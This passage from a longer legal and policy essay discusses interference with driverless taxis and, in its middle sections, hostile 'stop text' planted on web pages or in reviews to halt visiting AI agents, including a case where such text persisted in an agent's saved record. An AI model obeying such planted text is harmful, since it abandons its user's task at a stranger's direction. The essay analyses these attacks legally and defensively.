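Denver's prosecutors said there was no crime because there was no damage. Colorado's criminal mischief law does require damage, but other parts of the state's criminal code don't. Second-degree criminal tampering covers interfering with someone else's property to cause inconvenience or annoyance. Another section forbids knowingly throwing any object at a vehicle, and a third forbids obstructing a street. As worded, all three could apply to a man who boxes in a taxi and eggs it. The prosecutors haven't publicly explained why they wouldn't use them.

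California's Vehicle Code forbids tampering with a vehicle without the owner's consent, even if the tampering does no damage. A prosecutor could argue that putting a traffic cone on a driverless car's hood is tampering, and a defence lawyer could respond that the cone changed nothing about the car. No court seems to have settled the question.

False imprisonment fits the worst cases much better. KQED reported that two men stood in front of a Waymo on San Francisco's Mission Street and demanded the phone number of the woman inside, whom they could hold there without touching the car. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) describes a man who punched the windows of a Waymo that January, tried to lift it, and yelled that he wanted to kill the three passengers for giving money to a robot. The law doesn't normally expect victims to escape past someone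 who is threatening to kill them, so the charge could still apply even though passengers can open the doors. In California, violence or menace also makes false imprisonment a more serious offence.

#### Laws written for automated vehicles

It was already an offence in Britain to tamper with the brakes or another part of a vehicle's mechanism. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* extends "mechanism" to software and to equipment that lets something other than a person in the vehicle control its motion. The change took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*.

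This probably helps with people who cover a car's sensors. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car* describes a man doing this to a couple's taxi. Scott Moura, who runs a transport research programme at the University of California, Berkeley, compared blocked sensors to a blindfold on a driver. But someone who puts a cone on the road ahead hasn't touched any mechanism.

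An older offence may cover that person. In England and Wales, it is a crime to put something on a road or interfere with a vehicle if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. Putting a cone in a fast lane could qualify, but putting one in front of a taxi at the kerb probably wouldn't. In an earlier consultation, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered whether automated vehicles needed new offences and whether to extend this one to Scotland.

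It isn't clear that any US state has a law specifically against interfering with driverless cars, and prosecutors in the known cases have used ordinary offences. A new law would need careful drafting, because a broad ban on interfering with an automated vehicle could apply to a pedestrian who steps out in front of one, a road worker who sets out cones, or a resident who moves a stuck taxi away from a driveway. A narrower offence would cover people who deliberately immobilise a vehicle without a lawful reason, and would treat loss of the vehicle's use as the harm.

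### Prosecutions and lawsuits so far

The known criminal cases in San Francisco concern damage. In 2024 the city's District Attorney charged one person with 17 counts of vandalism over slashed tyres, each alleging more than $400 of damage. The charges in the 2025 case against the man who allegedly progressed from cones to windshields are also all for vandalism, three alleging damage above $400 and one alleging less damage by someone with earlier convictions. Even if a California court treated egg as damage, the cleaning costs reported in Denver, at most about $286 a car, would be below the $400 threshold.

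Waymo's two civil suits from 2024 both concern alleged damage to its cars, so neither tests whether a company can recover money for a stop that damages nothing. Dodds, in the *Independent*, put the total claim at about $271,000. One defendant allegedly rammed a Waymo from behind with a Tesla and threatened the employee who came to the scene. The other allegedly slashed the tyres of 19 vehicles. Jalopnik's *Waymo Is Suing 2 Alleged Vandals For Over $270,000 In Damages* lists the claim in the tyre case as $21,898.76 in compensation, or about $1,150 per vehicle, and $66,000 in punitive damages.

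In principle, Waymo can sue for trespass to chattels, an old civil wrong that covers deliberately depriving an owner of movable property for a substantial time, even if the property comes back intact. But the damages would be tiny. If a taxi earns $30 an hour and a cone holds it for 20 minutes, the lost fares are $10. Thirty such stops would cost Waymo $300, which wouldn't pay for a day of a lawyer's time. A court order to stay away from the cars would be worth more to Waymo than the money, because anyone who broke it could go to jail for contempt of court.

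### Text that stops a visiting agent

Computer law has an advantage over vandalism law because it can treat lost availability as damage. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One part of it forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. That part fits tampering with web agents poorly, because the agent fetches the text itself and the person who posts it never enters the agent's computer.

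Another part forbids intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation by knowingly transmitting information or a command. The Act defines damage to include impairing the availability of a program or system, so a prosecutor could argue that an agent which has stopped working is an unavailable program. The defence would reply that the agent worked as its makers intended and only read a page it had requested. That reply isn't conclusive, because a server that crashes on a malformed message has also only processed its input. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 raises a similar issue because it forbids unauthorised acts intended to impair the operation of a computer.

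No court seems to have ruled on text of this kind. The outcome would probably depend on who placed it and how far its effects spread:

- A blogger who asks agents to leave has put up something like a sign. An agent can obey it and carry on elsewhere, so the case against the blogger is weak.
- A stranger who posts a comment in a shop's reviews to disable customers' agents has no such excuse. Neither the shop nor the customers agreed to it.
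- An owner's text might also keep an agent from working after it leaves the site, as the test string did when it stayed in the Wikipedia agent's saved record. Control over a page doesn't obviously include control over a visitor's later work on other sites.

Even a good claim may be too small to bring, because a private suit under the Act generally requires at least $5,000 of losses within a year. If each stopped task costs its user $2, reaching that threshold takes 2,500 stopped tasks, probably spread among many people who don't know of one another.

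### A site owner's right to keep agents out

The most important court ruling on unwanted agents comes from Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued in November 2025, after telling Perplexity to stop. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred the assistant from customers' Amazon accounts while the case went on. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), she reasoned that a customer's permission did not replace Amazon's.

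On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that ban. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that when a user sends the agent to Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under either the federal act or its Californian equivalent. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that this was the first federal appeals court to consider how the federal act applies to such agents.

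The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision. It argues that Perplexity's customers operate the tool, much as they operate any browser. If a shop could make that a federal offence by sending the browser's maker a letter, EFF says, it could shut down tools that help people compare its prices with a rival's. Amazon relies on a 2016 decision in which the same court held that Facebook could revoke another company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords, and that the company broke the law by continuing after a warning letter.

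The two rulings are consistent if the difference is who operates the software. On that reading, a company that runs an agent on its own servers, with little direction from the user, might still count as gaining access. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court decided on the facts presented, and the ruling concerned only a preliminary ban.

The decision limits whom a site can sue for hacking, but it doesn't force the site to serve agents. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* predicts that companies will rely more on their terms of service. That suits Amazon, whose customers have accounts and have accepted its terms. It helps a blogger much less, because a breach-of-contract claim is hard to bring against a reader who never agreed to any terms.

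The ruling also complicates the case for stop text. If the user is the visitor, a site owner who disables an agent disables the user's tool, and the user may not know that the owner objects.

Website owners who don't want to go to court can use technical barriers. Anubis, an open-source program, makes each visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before the page loads. A person with a laptop barely notices one puzzle, but a crawler that fetches millions of pages has to do a lot of computing. Nepenthes gives crawlers an endless supply of slow-loading generated pages that link only to more such pages. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, announced in March 2025, leads crawlers that break a site's rules into pages written by AI.

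Developers built these tools to stop bulk collection, and an agent that drives an ordinary browser can often pass the puzzle. The puzzle is the easiest to defend legally, since an owner who sets it is only deciding whom to serve. A maze deliberately wastes the visitor's resources, which brings it closer to an attack. For an owner who wants agents to stay away, a plain refusal is better than a maze or a hidden stop text, because the agent can report the refusal and the user can then open the page themselves.

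### The dispute over protest

Safe Street Rebel's case starts with the public's lack of consent. One organiser told Kerr that people in San Francisco had become "unwilling beta testers". The group denies being against technology, and many members say they work in tech. Manissa Maharawal of American University, who studies protests against the tech industry, told KQED that companies try things out in the city "with very little input from anyone who lives here".

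The activists also point to harm the cars do when no one is using cones to stop them. The group says it catalogued hundreds of near misses and blunders, including cars running red lights and one hitting a bus from behind. The city's own count of blocked rescue operations supports the more serious part of this complaint.

Operators answer that their cars are far safer than human drivers, and by 2026 the injury figures strongly support this claim. On this view, a person who stops a taxi with a traffic cone takes the safer vehicle out of service and may leave its next passenger to ride with a more dangerous driver. The stopped car can also block the buses and ambulances that the protesters want to protect. Riders object more simply that they chose a lawful taxi and a stranger kept them from using it.

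The safety figures show that people on the street are less likely to be hurt, but they don't measure whether those people consented, and they leave out patients whose ambulances arrive late. Still, no city asks each pedestrian for permission before it licenses a learner driver. Consent to traffic has to come through public decisions, and California made one when its commission voted three to one. The activists have a better complaint about who decided, since a state body overrode a city whose own emergency services had objected.

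The cone protesters have since got some of what they wanted through ordinary politics. In July 2026 a San Francisco supervisor pressed for fines on companies whose cars impede emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). That October, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported a state rule that penalises blockages of more than 30 minutes. The rule would cover the 40-minute ambulance delay during the 2025 blackout, but not a firehouse driveway blocked for ten minutes. No evidence shows that the cones led to the rule, and years of complaints from firefighters seem a more likely cause.

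A political motive gives limited protection in court. The US Supreme Court said in *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965) that demonstrators have no right to cordon off a street, but Britain's Supreme Court held in *DPP v Ziegler* (2021) that protesters who deliberately block a road may have a lawful excuse.

A blogger has a stronger claim to block web agents than a protester has to stop a driverless taxi with a traffic cone. The blogger controls the page and pays for the server, while neither the protester nor the taxi company owns the street.

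### What deterrence can reach

Deterrence works best on repeat offenders. In the tyre-slashing case, police arrested a suspect on 26 June 2024 and released him two days later. They arrested him again on 3 July after linking him to 17 more slashings, according to KQED's *Man Charged in 17 Waymo Tire Slashings Was Caught by Robotaxis' Cameras*. A judge then kept the suspect, who pleaded not guilty, in custody. The cars had filmed all 17 incidents, but filming didn't prevent them, since they allegedly all happened within three days.

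Camera footage is no use if prosecutors don't think the filmed conduct is a crime, as in Denver. A law that clearly made it an offence to immobilise a vehicle would help more there than better footage.

One-off pranks are harder to deter. If a prankster has a 1 in 50 chance of a $250 fine, the expected penalty is $5, the same as the no-show fee that Riley Walz's friends risked in their prank. Raising the fine helps only if people believe they might have to pay it, and masks like Safe Street Rebel's make it less likely that they will.

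Deterrence barely works against hostile text on web pages. The author may be anonymous and in another country, the loss from each stopped task is small, and many users never learn why their agent gave up. A website that hosts a hostile comment can delete it and close the account long before a court could act. Such moderation doesn't help when the site's owner wrote the text, so builders still need agents that can continue a task without relying on any one page.

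Gathering evidence also intrudes on privacy, because a car that films a vandal films everyone else on the street. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) reported that the company disabled a taxi and alerted the police to two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it. The case shows that an operator can watch its own passengers and hold them for the police as well as record attackers, even though many people would want the company to step in there. People on the pavement have even less choice, since they never ordered a ride or accepted any terms. An operator could intrude less by keeping footage only when someone touches or blocks a car, deleting the rest quickly, and giving clips to the police only for a specific incident or under a court order.
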